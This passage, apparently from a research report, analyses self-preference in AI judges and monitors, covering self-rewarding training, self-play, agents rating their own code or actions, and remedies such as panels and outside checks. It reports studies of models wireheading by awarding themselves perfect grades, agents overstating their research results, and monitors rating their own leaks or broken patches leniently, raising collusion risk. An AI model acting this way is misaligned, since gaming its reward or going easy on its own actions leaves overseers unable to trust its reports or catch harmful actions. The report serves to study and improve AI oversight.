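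This is good evidence that a model can become too optimistic about answers it keeps revising, but it isn't evidence of excess self-preference. The measure includes no proxy answers, and a grader that overrated all fluent text would give the same result.

### Grade inflation and confident mistakes

In the loops described so far, training rewards the answers that get high grades. If it also rewards the model for the grade it writes, the model can get more reward by writing a higher number. *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (2025) tested this with Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B on three tasks. Wireheading means manipulating the source of a reward instead of doing the task the reward is meant to encourage. Models whose own grades determined their rewards learned to give themselves perfect tens while neglecting the task. The problem mostly went away when the models still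 graded themselves but the grades were not used as rewards.

A model that gives its own answers a ten may have learned to give every answer a ten. If it also gave tens to other models' bad answers, the change would be grade inflation rather than self-preference. That would need a different remedy, because hiding who wrote each answer doesn't help when the grader gives them all full marks.

Other methods infer a grade from the model's behaviour instead of asking for one. *Learning to Reason Without External Rewards* uses the model's confidence in its own answer as the only reward. On mathematics benchmarks, the resulting models did as well as those trained by GRPO with an outside reward. This can work because a model is often more confident when it is right, so rewarding confidence tends to reward correct reasoning.

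The same reward does harm when the model is confidently wrong. *Breaking the Self-Confirming Loop* describes how a model can give its own mistake too much credit, train on it and become more likely to repeat it. A majority vote shows how this happens. Suppose a model gives the same wrong answer to a question 60% of the time and the right answer 40% of the time. If it answers five times and rewards the majority, the wrong answer wins with probability

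0.6⁵ + 5 × 0.6⁴ × 0.4 + 10 × 0.6³ × 0.4² ≈ 0.68

The model then trains towards the wrong answer on most attempts. If the figures were reversed, the same vote would improve the model. Voting therefore strengthens the model's most common answer, whether that answer is right or wrong. This is the agreement explanation for self-preference, applied to training.

*Breaking the Self-Confirming Loop* attributes the failure to three properties of the rewards: they are noisy, they depend too closely on the model's own predictions, and they overreward wrong answers more than they underreward right ones. An earlier version, *Diagnosing and Mitigating System Bias in Self-Rewarding RL* (Tan and colleagues, 2025), reports that using rewards from a varied group of models improved results by 13.6% over using rewards from the model alone. The results were still 3.6% below those from rewards checked against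 correct answers. Most of the loss from self-grading therefore came from relying on one model's judgments, although the method also changed which attempts the model trained on.

These results are consistent with the success of confidence rewards, because how well a self-generated reward works depends on how often the model is confidently wrong. That varies with the model, the questions and the length of training. Before training, a developer can check this by measuring how often the model's most confident or most common answer is correct on a few hundred questions with known answers.

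### Self-play with and without a verifier

In self-play, a model learns by competing with itself or by setting itself problems. The method works well in games such as Go, where the rules determine the winner. With language models, one copy often writes problems as the "challenger" and another answers them as the "solver". The challenger gets a higher reward for problems that are neither too easy nor impossible, so the difficulty can rise as the solver improves.

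When a verifier checks the answers, the model doesn't have to judge them. In *Absolute Zero* (Zhao and colleagues, 2025), one model invents small programming puzzles and solves them, while a Python interpreter runs the code and determines the correct result. The model's preferences can't make a wrong answer count as correct, but they can still affect which puzzles it invents, and it may neglect a whole area of programming.

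*R-Zero* (Huang and colleagues, 2025) removes the verifier. The challenger writes mathematics problems, and the solver's most common answer to each is treated as correct. The challenger gets the highest reward when the solver's answers are split about evenly, which is meant to encourage problems at the edge of the solver's ability. The solver improved at first, but as the problems became harder, the share for which its most common answer was correct fell from 79% in the first round to 63% in the third.

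Ambiguous problems also split the solver's answers, so the challenger can earn a high reward by writing them. A developer who runs such a loop for many rounds needs to track label accuracy as well as the solver's scores. In a domain without a verifier, the developer has to pay people to solve a sample of the new problems in each round.

### When luck looks like progress

A loop can also report progress that never happened without any bias in its grader. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, studied loops in which Qwen models rewrite their own instructions. The model's parameters stay the same. In each round:

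1. The model sees its current instruction and four of its failures, and writes four new versions of the instruction.
2. A script checks how many questions the model answers correctly with each version, using a small selection set.
3. The loop adopts the best version if it scores higher than the current instruction.

The winner's curse is the tendency of the best of several noisy scores to be too high. Suppose the four versions are equally good, and their scores differ only by chance. With n questions and a random variance of v per question, the best score will on average exceed the true value by about

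1.03 × √(v ÷ n)

The number 1.03 is the expected maximum of four independent draws from a standard normal distribution. With v = 0.05, which is typical of these experiments, the excess is 5.8 percentage points for 16 questions and 1.4 points for 256.

Hu and Tang also scored versions of the instruction on 600 separate questions. The first rewrite of a one-sentence instruction often helped, but only 4% to 39% of later versions were improvements, depending on the model and task. In their preregistered study, when the loop used 16 questions for selection, its final score on them was 13 to 20 points higher than its accuracy on the separate questions. With 256 selection questions, the gap was 1 to 5 points.

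Stricter rules for adopting a new version didn't reliably improve the final result. A larger selection set gave larger real gains on TREC, a test of sorting questions by type, but not on GSM8K. One reason may be that an instruction that scored well by luck is hard to replace. If luck added eight points to the current instruction's score, a new version that is truly two points better will usually score lower on the same questions. This protects the loop from many harmful changes but may also block useful ones.

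The most practical remedy is to keep 64 questions out of selection and use them to compare the starting instruction with the current one. This removes the average overstatement, but a single estimate is still off by about six points.

The study graded answers for correctness, so it provides no evidence that models favour themselves. It does show that a rising score in a loop is poor evidence of bias as well as of improvement. A researcher who wants to separate luck from a biased grader can score the final system in three ways. The figures are invented:

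| Grader | Questions | Score |
|---|---|---|
| The model itself | Those used for selection | 80 |
| The model itself | New | 72 |
| Outside grader | New | 65 |

The fall from 80 to 72 comes from luck, since only the questions changed, while the seven-point gap between 72 and 65 comes from the graders. If the model already scored its answers three points above the outside grader before the loop began, the loop added the other four points of leniency or taste. Scoring another model's answers in the same way would show whether those four points apply only to the model's own answers.

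### Letting a model set its own reward

In *Self-reward can elicit diverse model personas*, Ziqian Zhong (2026) used GRPO to train Qwen3.5-2B, a very small model, on rewards it gave itself. The model answered 2,400 prompts, mostly about itself, AI risk and moral dilemmas, and after each answer chose a reward from 0 to 9 without any criteria. In the post, Zhong describes the work as mostly a toy project, and the results are exploratory.

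In half of the 60 runs, the model was simply asked what reward it would give its response. In the other half, it was told that it was in training and could use the chance to shape itself. Unlike in the wireheading experiment, the model got no extra reward for naming a high number, so it could raise its reward only by writing answers that it would then rate more highly.

All 60 runs ended up somewhat different, although they started from the same model and used the same prompts in the same order. Some models claimed to have human-like feelings, some wrote about loving the universe, and others produced strings of hyphenated words. One learned to say in its answers that they were complete and deserved full marks. Before training, the model always said it had no feelings. Many trained versions said they did, but Zhong found that many of them answered yes to almost any question, so these claims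 are poor evidence about what the models are like.

Such different results could arise as in the toy model, where random sampling makes a trait slightly more common in one run than in another, and training on self-chosen rewards then amplifies the difference. The grader changes at the same time, so its preferences can shift along with the model's writing habits. A single stable preference in the original model would have pushed the runs in more similar directions. But Zhong didn't test most of the design choices separately, and a larger model or more ordinary prompts might produce different results.

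The experiment also fits the earlier point about uniform favour. Before training, when the model graded its own answer with a single number, it chose 9 in 42 of 71 cases. GRPO compares answers within a group, so only the differences between these marks, not their high level, could guide the training.

A useful follow-up would be to swap the graders between runs. If each trained model gave high marks only to answers in its own new style, then each run would have produced a different preference. If all the models gave high marks to answers containing a claim of success, the runs would share a weakness that developers could look for in advance.

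### Models that do AI research

In recursive self-improvement, AI systems help build better AI systems, which then help build still better ones. Research involves more judgment than the loops above, because someone has to choose which ideas to test, which results to trust and when to start again.

In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026), the research group Epoch AI tested six recent models on tasks from its own work. Epoch graded the output by hand and found that no model met the standard it expects of its employees on any task. The models relied on their first attempts, struggled to pick out key findings, and preferred their own output to human work that Epoch judged to be better.

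This is closer to real research than most experiments on self-preference, but the preference could have several causes. A model may favour its own work, favour AI-written work in general, or miss the flaws in what it wrote. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes an example of the last problem from an earlier round of the project. GPT-6 Astra ran an experiment with too low a limit on output length, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then reported these failures as a key finding about the models it was testing. A model that makes this mistake as a researcher will probably make it again as a reviewer, and may prefer its flawed report to a sound one by a person.

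Having the model also grade a proxy answer, here another model's report that human graders scored as low as the model's own, would show whether the preference is specific to its own work.

Models can also overstate their research results. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) asked agents to invent a training method as good as self-distillation, a recent human method from *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* that the agents hadn't seen. The best attempt achieved 15% of the human method's gain, despite experiments that used thousands of dollars' worth of computing, and the agents' write-ups overstated what they had found. The agents may have favoured their own ideas. Another possible reason is the winner's curse, since an agent that tries many variants and reports the best score will overstate its result even without such a preference.

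None of this yet shows that self-preference slows recursive self-improvement. For that, the model would have to choose worse research directions because they were its own, and the choices would have to reduce later progress. Suppose that in each round a model chooses between its own idea, which would raise performance by one point, and a human idea, which would raise it by two. The figures are invented:

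| Who chooses | Picks the weaker idea | Gain over ten rounds |
|---|---|---|
| A perfect judge | 0% | 20 points |
| The model, when another model wrote the weaker idea | 50% | 15 points |
| The model, when it wrote the weaker idea itself | 70% | 13 points |

Poor judgment accounts for five of the seven points lost here, and self-preference accounts for the other two. If we compared the model only with the perfect judge, we would attribute all seven to self-preference.

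A real experiment would start several research projects from the same model. Each project would have the same computing budget and the same pool of ideas, drawn from that model, other models and people. In one group, the model would choose which ideas to pursue. In another, the choice would be made by an unrelated model that is equally good at predicting which ideas work. A third group would run a short trial of each idea and choose by the results, with the computing used for the trials counted against its budget. The experimenter would then compare the final systems on tasks that were not used in making any of the choices.

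If the projects in which the model chose for itself gained less from the same amount of computing, and the difference disappeared when the weaker ideas came from another model, that would be strong evidence that self-preference slows progress. The experimenter would also need to track which kinds of ideas survive to find out whether self-preference misdirects progress, because both groups of projects could gain equally on the chosen measure while one gradually dropped every approach unfamiliar to the original model.

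As models write more of the ideas, a self-preferring model will have fewer outside ideas to reject. Its preferences among its own ideas may then matter more, and tests that compare its work with work by people or other models won't detect those preferences.

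## Using a model to oversee its own work

When a coding agent proposes a change, a developer may want it reviewed before it takes effect, and the reviewer is often another call to a language model. This monitor rates the action's quality or risk, or decides whether to let it through. There are three common ways to set up the review:

- In the same conversation, the next message asks the agent to rate what it has just done.
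- In a fresh conversation, a new copy of the same model reads the change without having seen the agent's work.
- A different model reads the change.

Asking a model to check its own work in the same conversation is simple and takes little extra computation, because the model can reuse what it stored when processing the earlier messages. But doing so can also make the model a more lenient monitor.

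### The same action in different places

To measure this leniency, which they call self-attribution bias, Khullar and colleagues compared ratings of the same action in three formats. The baseline is a fresh conversation. In the previous-turn format, the action appears in the model's own last message and the user then asks for a rating. In the same-turn format, the model produces the action and rates it in one response. They tested ten models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, mainly on four kinds of task:

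- **Bug fixes.** Models wrote patches for issues from SWE-bench, a collection of real software problems, and each project's tests showed whether a patch worked.
- **Insecure code.** The researchers planted comments in the files to push the agent towards unsafe code, and kept only the patches where this succeeded.
- **Computer use.** Models rated the risk of actions in 200 prepared situations, half of them involving phishing or scam emails.
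- **Confidential email.** An assistant in a simulated company could leak documents to outsiders.

All the models showed the bias, though not on every task. In the email simulation, Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated a real leak 9 or 10 out of 10 for risk in a fresh conversation, but 0 when the leak appeared as its own action. Changes in the opposite direction were five to ten times rarer.

The evidence is weaker for simpler tasks with prepared material. On open-ended ethical questions, models were more often lenient towards essays attributed to them, according to the paper's text, but seven of the ten are listed as harsher in its table.

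### Good and bad patches become harder to separate

If a monitor added two points to every patch, a developer could raise the approval threshold by two points and get the same decisions. Raising the threshold wouldn't work if the monitor added points mainly to broken patches.

AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) can detect this difference. Here, it is the probability that a randomly chosen working patch gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen broken one, counting a tie as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. Suppose two working patches get ratings of 9 and 7, and three broken ones get 8, 4 and 2. The working patch has the higher rating in five of the six possible pairs, so AUROC is 5/6, or 0.83. Adding a point to all five ratings leaves AUROC unchanged, but adding two points to only the broken patches' ratings lowers it to 4/6, or 0.67.

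The table shows the results when GPT-5 rated its own bug fixes:

| Where GPT-5 gave the rating | AUROC | Pairs in the wrong order |
|---|---|---|
| Fresh conversation | 0.99 | 1 in 100 |
| Previous-turn format | 0.92 | 8 in 100 |
| Same-turn format | 0.89 | 11 in 100 |

Ratings rose more for broken patches than for working ones, so a stricter threshold could not fully correct the problem. The baseline of 0.99 is very high for a model checking its own mistakes, perhaps because many of the broken patches had obvious faults. If so, patches with subtler faults would be harder to separate from working ones in any format.

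AUROC doesn't show how many bad actions a monitor approves, because that also depends on the threshold. The fivefold rise in approvals mentioned at the start of this report comes from the insecure-code task, not from the bug fixes in the table. Khullar and colleagues don't name the monitor or give the underlying rates when they report this rise, so it could be from 1% to 5% or from 15% to 75%.

### Why tests on other models' actions miss the effect

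Developers often test a monitor on a fixed set of actions by people or other models. Khullar and colleagues found that much or all of the leniency disappears in such a test, even when the actions appear in the monitor's own turn. The effect is strongest when the monitor actually wrote the action and the conversation also presents it as the monitor's own. Invented ratings for a broken patch show the consequence:

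| Who wrote the patch | Fresh conversation | Monitor's previous turn | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another model | 3.0 | 3.2 | 0.2 |
| The monitor | 3.0 | 5.0 | 2.0 |

A test on other models' patches measures only the 0.2 increase. If the developer then set the approval threshold at 4, the monitor would reject the other model's broken patch but approve its own.

The paper's AUROC figures make this comparison less cleanly because they come from two different monitors. When GPT-5 rated its own patches, AUROC was 0.89 in the same-turn format and 0.92 in the previous-turn format. When Claude Sonnet 4 rated GPT-5's patches, it was 0.99 in both. The gap could partly reflect a difference between the two models, not only whether the monitor wrote the patches. One passage of the paper attributes all four figures to Claude Sonnet 4, but the caption of the corresponding graph shows that the lower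 two came from GPT-5.

Better evidence comes from an experiment in which the models rated one another's patches as well as their own. The increase in ratings occurred mainly when a monitor rated its own patches. In computer-use tasks, however, ratings shifted even though the monitors had produced none of the actions. A fixed test can therefore reveal some leniency, but a good result doesn't rule it out.

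Khullar and colleagues suggest that a monitor in some way recognises its own answer. It could also be responding to familiar wording. Agreement with the answer is a less likely explanation, at least for the bug fixes. A model that shared the misconception behind its patch should also miss the fault in a fresh conversation, but in fresh conversations GPT-5 rarely rated a broken patch above a working one.

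This may also be why more reasoning didn't remove the effect. Extra reasoning helps a monitor that needs more time to find a fault, but these monitors could often identify bad actions without it when they saw the action in a fresh conversation. Claude Sonnet 4 didn't consistently improve on insecure code when given a larger reasoning budget. Longer reasoning did weaken the bias in some cases, possibly because it made the conversation less like one the model would have produced.

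### Mistakes that nobody asks the model to check

In those experiments, someone asked the monitor for a rating. An agent in the middle of a task often has to notice a mistake without being asked. Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, tested this by placing the same error either in the user's message or in the model's own reply, then counting how often the model still reached the right answer:

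blind spot = 1 − (accuracy with the error in its reply ÷ accuracy with the error in the user's message)

A model's blind spot is scored 0 if it recovers equally often from its own errors and the user's, and 1 if it recovers only from the user's. The tests used 286 trivial questions, 1,313 school mathematics problems with errors inserted by GPT-4.1, and 448 problems with real errors from model-written solutions. The average blind spot was 64.5% across 14 open models without special training for reasoning, and 41.4% for Claude Sonnet 4.

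The tested model did not write the errors, so this experiment doesn't measure whether the model prefers its own text. The two conditions also differ in more than apparent authorship, because a user's message calls for a reply, while a model that has already answered can stop. Tsui therefore limits the claim to the text's role in the conversation.

Asking a monitor for a rating makes it check an action, even if it is then too lenient. Without such a request, a model may never start checking. This difference may explain why the blind spot appears with text from other sources, where self-attribution bias is often weak or absent.

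Training data seem to be part of the cause. In four common datasets for fine-tuning chat models, the typical example contained none of the words, such as "wait" or "however", that often introduce a correction. Two collections of reasoning traces had medians of 30 and 170 such words per example. Adding "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot by 89.3% on average. Fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B on 5,306 reasoning traces reduced it by 76.0%. On the school mathematics problems, the fine-tuned model recovered from 36.3% of errors in its own reply and 55.6% of those in the user's message, so its blind spot fell from 0.971 to 1 − 0.363/0.556 = 0.347.

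Tsui also found a direction in the internal activity of two small models that distinguished errors in their own replies from errors in user messages. Shifting the activity towards the pattern for user messages made the models correct more errors in their own replies, which is evidence that correction depends partly on whose message contains the error. Adding "Wait" barely moved the activity along this direction, so it seems to work through a different mechanism.

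Reasoning models had small or even negative blind spots, but reasoning failed to remove self-attribution bias. These findings are compatible because a model can learn to interrupt itself during a solution and still be lenient when it rates a finished action.

Tsui also tested errors that models had made themselves and left uncorrected. When the same errors appeared in a user's message, the models caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of them, which suggests they could have corrected those errors the first time. The rest are harder to interpret, because the models may have lacked the necessary knowledge. A fresh conversation can remove the effect of the model's role, but it can't supply missing knowledge. The models might have caught more errors if they had been explicitly asked for a review.

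### Developers' tests and the effect of naming the author

Anthropic has published several tests of whether a model favours work that the prompt identifies as its own. *Bloom* (Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that generates such tests automatically. Researchers define a behaviour, and a model invents scenarios, plays the user and scores the tested model's response from 1 to 10. (This is a different team from the Gupta and colleagues of the agent demonstrations.)

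To test for self-preferential bias, the benchmark gives a model a subjective choice in which one option is tied to itself, such as picking the best of several similar research abstracts, one labelled as its own. The main measure is the share of scenarios that score at least 7. The benchmark covered 16 models, with three sets of 100 scenarios each.

In a closer comparison of four Claude models, Sonnet 4.5 had the lowest rate of self-preference under nearly all settings. This matches the result in its system card, Anthropic's published report on the model's testing. The order of the other three changed considerably with the reasoning effort of the model running the test. The rates are also hard to interpret as measures of bias, because an impartial model that has to choose one option will sometimes choose its own.

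Claude Opus 4.1 wrote and scored the scenarios, including those that tested Claude Opus 4.1. Its scores agreed fairly well with human scores on a separate set of 40 transcripts covering several behaviours, with a rank correlation of 0.86. This is useful evidence that its scores are generally accurate, but it doesn't specifically test whether Opus 4.1 scores itself or related models leniently.

More reasoning reduced the bias in Claude Sonnet 4 because the model more often noticed the conflict of interest and declined to judge its own option. It didn't spread its choices more evenly over the other options. The prompt made the conflict visible, but a follow-up question about an action may not. Declining is only a partial solution for a monitor, because someone else must then review the action.

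Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, the same model with different safeguards, reports a test closer to monitoring. Claude graded transcripts of unacceptable behaviour, such as misleading output or unauthorised actions. It saw each transcript attributed to another instance of Claude and, separately, to another frontier model. Mythos 5.1 was the first model since Claude Opus 4.7 to show a clear bias towards Claude, but the difference was only 0.1 points out of 10. Anthropic has since upgraded both models, as described in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

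Earlier models varied in how much favouritism they showed in the same kind of test. *Section 4b*, an online summary of the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, reports a bias of under 0.2 points for Mythos Preview and Claude Opus 4.6. Claude Haiku 4.5 had a larger bias, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 fell in between.

These small effects help to resolve the apparent conflict between the label effect that Chae and colleagues found and the finding by Khullar and colleagues that naming the author made little difference. The table puts the effects on a common footing by dividing each by the distance from the bottom to the top of its scale:

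| Study | What the models rated | Effect of naming the author | Share of the scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chae and colleagues | Sets of story elements | 0.43 points on a seven-point scale | 7% |
| Chae and colleagues | Research proposals | 0.20 points on a ten-point scale | 2% |
| Khullar and colleagues | Insecure patches | Typically within 0.5 points on a scale from 0 to 10 | Up to 5% |
| Anthropic, Mythos 5.1 | Transcripts of unacceptable behaviour | 0.1 points on a ten-point scale | 1% |

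The papers' results overlap more than their conclusions suggest. An effect that is clear in a study of labels can look negligible next to the larger shifts caused by a conversation's structure.

The tasks also differ, since a label can more easily sway a close judgment about story elements than a judgment about a patch with a definite fault. Neither experiment with labels tested an agent rating the result of an action it had just taken.

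The system-card test doesn't ask a model about its own action in the same conversation either, so a model could score close to zero on the test and still be lenient in that situation.

### A different model with the same blind spots

A different model has no earlier action of its own to defend, but it may still make the same mistakes as the agent. Suppose an agent and its reviewer each solve 90% of tasks. If their errors are independent, they will both be right or both be wrong on 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% of tasks. If they actually match on 91%, a standard measure of similarity called error consistency is

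error consistency = (observed match − match expected by chance) ÷ (1 − match expected by chance) = (0.91 − 0.82) ÷ 0.18 = 0.5

In this example, the two models fail together on 5.5% of tasks. The reviewer therefore fails on 55% of the tasks that the agent gets wrong, compared with 10% if their errors were independent. A reviewer can sometimes spot a bad solution to a problem it couldn't solve, so the 55% figure is only a rough guide to the share of errors it will miss.

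*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) refines this measure. Its version, CAPA, counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement. It also uses the probabilities the models give each option, so it can distinguish a confident choice from a near tie.

The study tested 39 models on 8,707 questions from MMLU-Pro, a difficult test of knowledge and reasoning. The models first answered in multiple-choice form, and these answers were used to measure each model's accuracy and its similarity to each of nine judges. The models then answered the same questions in free text, and the judges marked those answers right or wrong without an answer key.

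Judges gave higher marks to models that made mistakes similar to their own, with an average correlation of 0.84 between marks and similarity. The higher marks were partly deserved, because capable models tend to resemble capable judges and also answer more questions correctly. After controlling for accuracy, the correlation ranged from 0.35 to 0.65 across the nine judges and was statistically significant for each. For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B's answers correct and 67% of Llama-3.1-70B's, even though the smaller Qwen model scored 41% on the multiple-choice version and the Llama model scored 51%.

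This is a reason not to choose a reviewer by brand alone, but it doesn't show that judges favour related models because they are related. A judge may just accept a mistake it would also make. Goel and colleagues also say their results don't establish causation, which would require making a model less similar without making it less capable.

A comparison of 130 models suggests that shared mistakes may become a bigger problem as models improve. Researchers grouped models of similar accuracy and compared each one only with models from other developers. More accurate models made more similar mistakes, and question difficulty explained little of the trend. These were multiple-choice tests of models available by early 2025, so today's coding agents could overlap much more or much less. Still, a developer can't assume that two models fail independently just because different companies made them.

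Differences between models can also help when one supervises another's training. In a second experiment, small models labelled examples for larger ones to learn from. The students gained more on tasks where their mistakes differed from the supervisor's. The correlation between similarity and gain was −0.85, or −0.35 after controlling for the accuracy gap. On average, students started at 75.1% accuracy and gained 7.4 percentage points, more than the 4.1-point lead their supervisors had at the start. A weaker supervisor can therefore help a student if it has knowledge the student lacks.

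To choose between the three ways of reviewing an agent's work, a developer could collect its past patches with known test results and have each reviewer assess them. The figures here are invented:

| Reviewer | Broken patches approved | Working patches rejected |
|---|---|---|
| The agent, in the same conversation | 30% | 5% |
| The same model, in a fresh conversation | 18% | 5% |
| A different model, in a fresh conversation | 10% | 5% |

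Reviewing in a fresh conversation prevents 12 bad approvals per 100 broken patches, and switching to a different model as well prevents another eight. The second column is needed because a reviewer could avoid every bad approval by rejecting everything. The eight-point gap may mean that the agent's model repeats its own mistakes, or that the other model is a better reviewer. Having both models review broken patches written by a third would help separate these explanations.

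### Leniency and collusion

A monitor would be colluding if it deliberately let a bad action through to help the agent, perhaps because it took the agent to be a copy of itself. Anthropic cites this risk as a reason for testing self-preference. But neither the small label effect it found nor the other results described here show that a monitor intended to help an agent.

Some of the evidence points towards a simpler explanation than a model trying to protect copies of itself. In a fresh conversation, GPT-5 separated its own broken patches from working ones almost perfectly. If it had been trying to protect its copies and could recognise their code, it could have inflated the ratings there too. The self-correction blind spot also appears in trivial arithmetic, where hiding an error has no obvious purpose, and adding one word removes most of the blind spot.

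Leniency can do the same damage as collusion if it lets a harmful action through. Khullar and colleagues therefore argue that a model can be an unreliable monitor even if it isn't scheming, which means covertly pursuing its own goals. They also warn that a failure that resembles collusion may not prove that a model is scheming.

Evidence of collusion would have to show that a monitor's leniency serves a goal. An experimenter could have the monitor judge equally harmful actions at the same position in a conversation, where only some of the actions advance a goal it shares with the agent. If the monitor could identify both kinds as harmful but approved only those that advanced the goal, ordinary self-attribution bias would be a poor explanation.

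## Reducing self-preference in a judge

A good remedy makes a judge treat its own answers as it treats everyone else's. Getting it to vote for itself less often isn't the same thing. Suppose a judge picks its own wrong answers 50% of the time and equally wrong proxies 45% of the time, and a developer tries three remedies. The figures are invented:

| | Picks own wrong answer | Picks wrong proxy | Excess | Picks own right answer |
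|---|---|---|---|---|
| No remedy | 50% | 45% | 5 points | 90% |
| Better judging | 30% | 25% | 5 points | 92% |
| Fairer judging | 45% | 45% | 0 points | 90% |
| Overcorrection | 30% | 45% | −15 points | 65% |

Better judging and overcorrection both cut harmful self-preference by 20 points, but better judging leaves the judge's favouritism unchanged, while overcorrection turns it into a bias against the judge's own work. Most published tests of remedies report only harmful self-preference, and few report the favouritism separately.

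### An outside check

The safest remedy is to reduce how much of the score the judge decides. A developer lists what an answer has to get right, checks those points with a test suite or an answer key wherever one exists, and leaves the rest to the judge. Chen and colleagues point out that many subjective tasks have checkable parts, since even a persuasive essay makes factual claims. If checks decide 60 of an essay's 100 marks, a judge that inflates the score of its own work by 10% of the marks it controls adds four marks instead of ten.

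A test suite applies the same checks whoever wrote the answer, so it has no self-preference to correct. It takes time to write, and it can miss errors the test writer didn't think of. If the judge's own model wrote the tests, they could repeat a misconception in the answer.

People can also check the judge's decisions, but they are expensive, so it matters which cases they review. Chen and colleagues suggest sending them the kinds of task that the judge's model does badly. Another option is to send them cases where an unrelated model disagrees with the judge. Suppose a judge makes 40 mistakes in 1,000 comparisons, and an unrelated model disagrees with it on 120 comparisons that include 30 of those mistakes. Reviewing those 120 finds 30 mistakes, while reviewing 120 at random finds about five. Reviewing only disagreements would miss the ten mistakes that both models make, so people should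 still review some random cases.

### Another judge

If people and tests can't decide which answer is better, a developer can bar each model from judging its own answers, those of related models and those of models trained on its outputs. Mahbub and Feng recommend excluding the model under test from judging, but they didn't try it. The evidence for doing so is indirect. Models gained most from checking answers when the answers came from other model families, and preference leakage was weaker for more distantly related models.

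Excluding a judge only from scoring its own answers can create a new bias. Suppose models A, B and C score one another, all three are equally good, and A gives everyone one point less than the other judges do. B's and C's scores each average A's mark with one other judge's, so both fall by half a point. A's score comes only from B and C, so it doesn't fall. A therefore leads by half a point, although no model favoured itself. Using the same outside judges for every contestant avoids this.

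Chen and colleagues also recommend a larger, more capable judge. This can reduce the number of wrong verdicts even if the judge more often picks its own answer when that answer is worse. A model that loses 30 of 100 comparisons but picks its own answer in half of those gives 15 wrong verdicts in its own favor. A model that loses only five but picks its own answer in 86% of those gives about four. That is an improvement for a leaderboard, but it may not be for a monitor that has to catch the model's remaining mistakes.

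### Panels

Averaging several judges dilutes a bias that only one of them has. If one member of a panel of k judges favours its own answers by b, and every member shares a preference of size t for the same answers, then

panel's error = b/k + t

If three judges score an answer that one of them wrote, and that judge has a bias of 0.15 while the other two are fair, the average is off by 0.15/3 = 0.05. If all three also favor the answer's style by 0.08, the error rises to 0.05 + 0.08 = 0.13. Removing the self-judge eliminates the 0.05 but leaves the 0.08. Adding ten more judges with the same taste would also leave the 0.08. Chen, Wang and colleagues also derive that averaging works if the judges' biases are small or scatter around zero.

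A majority vote behaves differently, because the self-judge only matters when the other two disagree:

error from self-preference = b × probability that the other two judges split

- If the answers are equally good and each fair judge picks at random, they split half the time, and the error is 0.15 × 0.5 = 0.075.
- If the self-judge's answer is clearly worse and each fair judge sees this 90% of the time, they split 18% of the time, and the error is 0.15 × 0.18 = 0.027.

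A majority vote is therefore better than averaging for clear cases and worse for close ones, at least if the judges make their mistakes independently. They usually don't. If the errors of k judges each have variance v and a correlation of r with one another, the variance of their average is

v × (1 + (k − 1)r) ÷ k

With r = 0.6, three judges still have 73% of a single judge's variance, and no number of judges can bring it below 60%.

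Roytburg and colleagues measured agreement among the judges on the panel that Chen, Wang and colleagues had used. They found a Cohen's kappa of 0.60 to 0.68 for each pair of judges, where 0 is chance-level agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. They take this as a sign that the judges mostly agree on the correct answer. The judges could equally agree because they share a taste, and only a comparison with people can distinguish the two explanations.

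In *Breaking the Mirror*, Barzdukas, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) had people review 283 decisions that a panel of Phi-4, DeepSeek-V3 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet had made about news summaries. People agreed with 80.2% of the decisions. But when the panel overruled a Llama judge that had voted for its own summary, people agreed with the panel only 43.8% of the time.

We should expect a panel to be somewhat less accurate on the cases where it disagrees with the judge. If a panel is right 80% of the time and a judge 75%, and their errors are independent, the panel is right in only 0.8 × 0.25 ÷ (0.8 × 0.25 + 0.2 × 0.75) = 57% of their disagreements. Researchers look for self-preference in these disagreements, so a panel's overall accuracy isn't enough to determine how well it can detect or correct bias.

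Mahbub and Feng call a majority vote of decisive judges one of the most effective approaches, but again they do not test it. A useful test would give the same answers to a self-judge, a single unrelated judge and a panel, and compare their verdicts with human labels.

### A changed prompt

Removing authors' names and starting a fresh conversation take very little effort, and there is good evidence for the effect each one addresses, but neither removes a judge's preference for its own text when that text is unlabelled.

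Warning a judge about self-preference seems to do little. Barzdukas and colleagues told Llama-3.1-8B that evaluators tend to prefer their own outputs and asked it to choose its own summary only if it was objectively better. The warning corrected none of its wrong votes for itself. Their table also lists the warning as reversing 88% of the judge's correct votes for the other model and all of its correct votes for itself. These two figures are probably the shares of votes that stayed the same, since it would be very strange for a judge to keep every wrong vote and reverse nearly every correct one.

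#### One quality at a time

Yang and colleagues tested a more structured prompt on pairs of equally good answers:

1. The judge compares the two answers on relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity, and has to pick a winner on each.
2. The answer that wins at least three of the five is the overall winner.
3. The judge repeats this with the answers in the opposite order.

Asking a judge for five separate decisions instead of a general impression is meant to make it harder for a familiar style to sway the judge. Across four judges that favoured themselves, the average bias fell by 31.5%. Most of this came from LongCat-Flash-Chat, whose bias fell by 69.9%, from 0.307 to about 0.09. Yang and colleagues give the results for DeepSeek-V3.2, Gemma-3-12B and Gemma-3-27B only in a graph, but the overall figure implies that these three biases fell by about 10% or 19% on average, depending on how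 the researchers calculated it. All four biases fell, so the remedy may well help a little in general, but 31.5% is a poor guide to how much it would help a new judge.

Taking a majority vote across five qualities can also strengthen self-preference. If a judge picks its own answer 60% of the time on each quality, and the five decisions are independent, its answer will win the overall vote 68% of the time. The format helps only if asking about one quality at a time reduces self-preference enough to offset this increase.

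Yang and colleagues say that the judges did about as well after the remedy on the easy pairs, where one answer was clearly better, but they give no figures. Results on those pairs also wouldn't show a small loss of accuracy on close ones. Gemma-3-12B had scored below 80% on the easy pairs before the remedy, so by the researchers' own rule its bias score shouldn't count.

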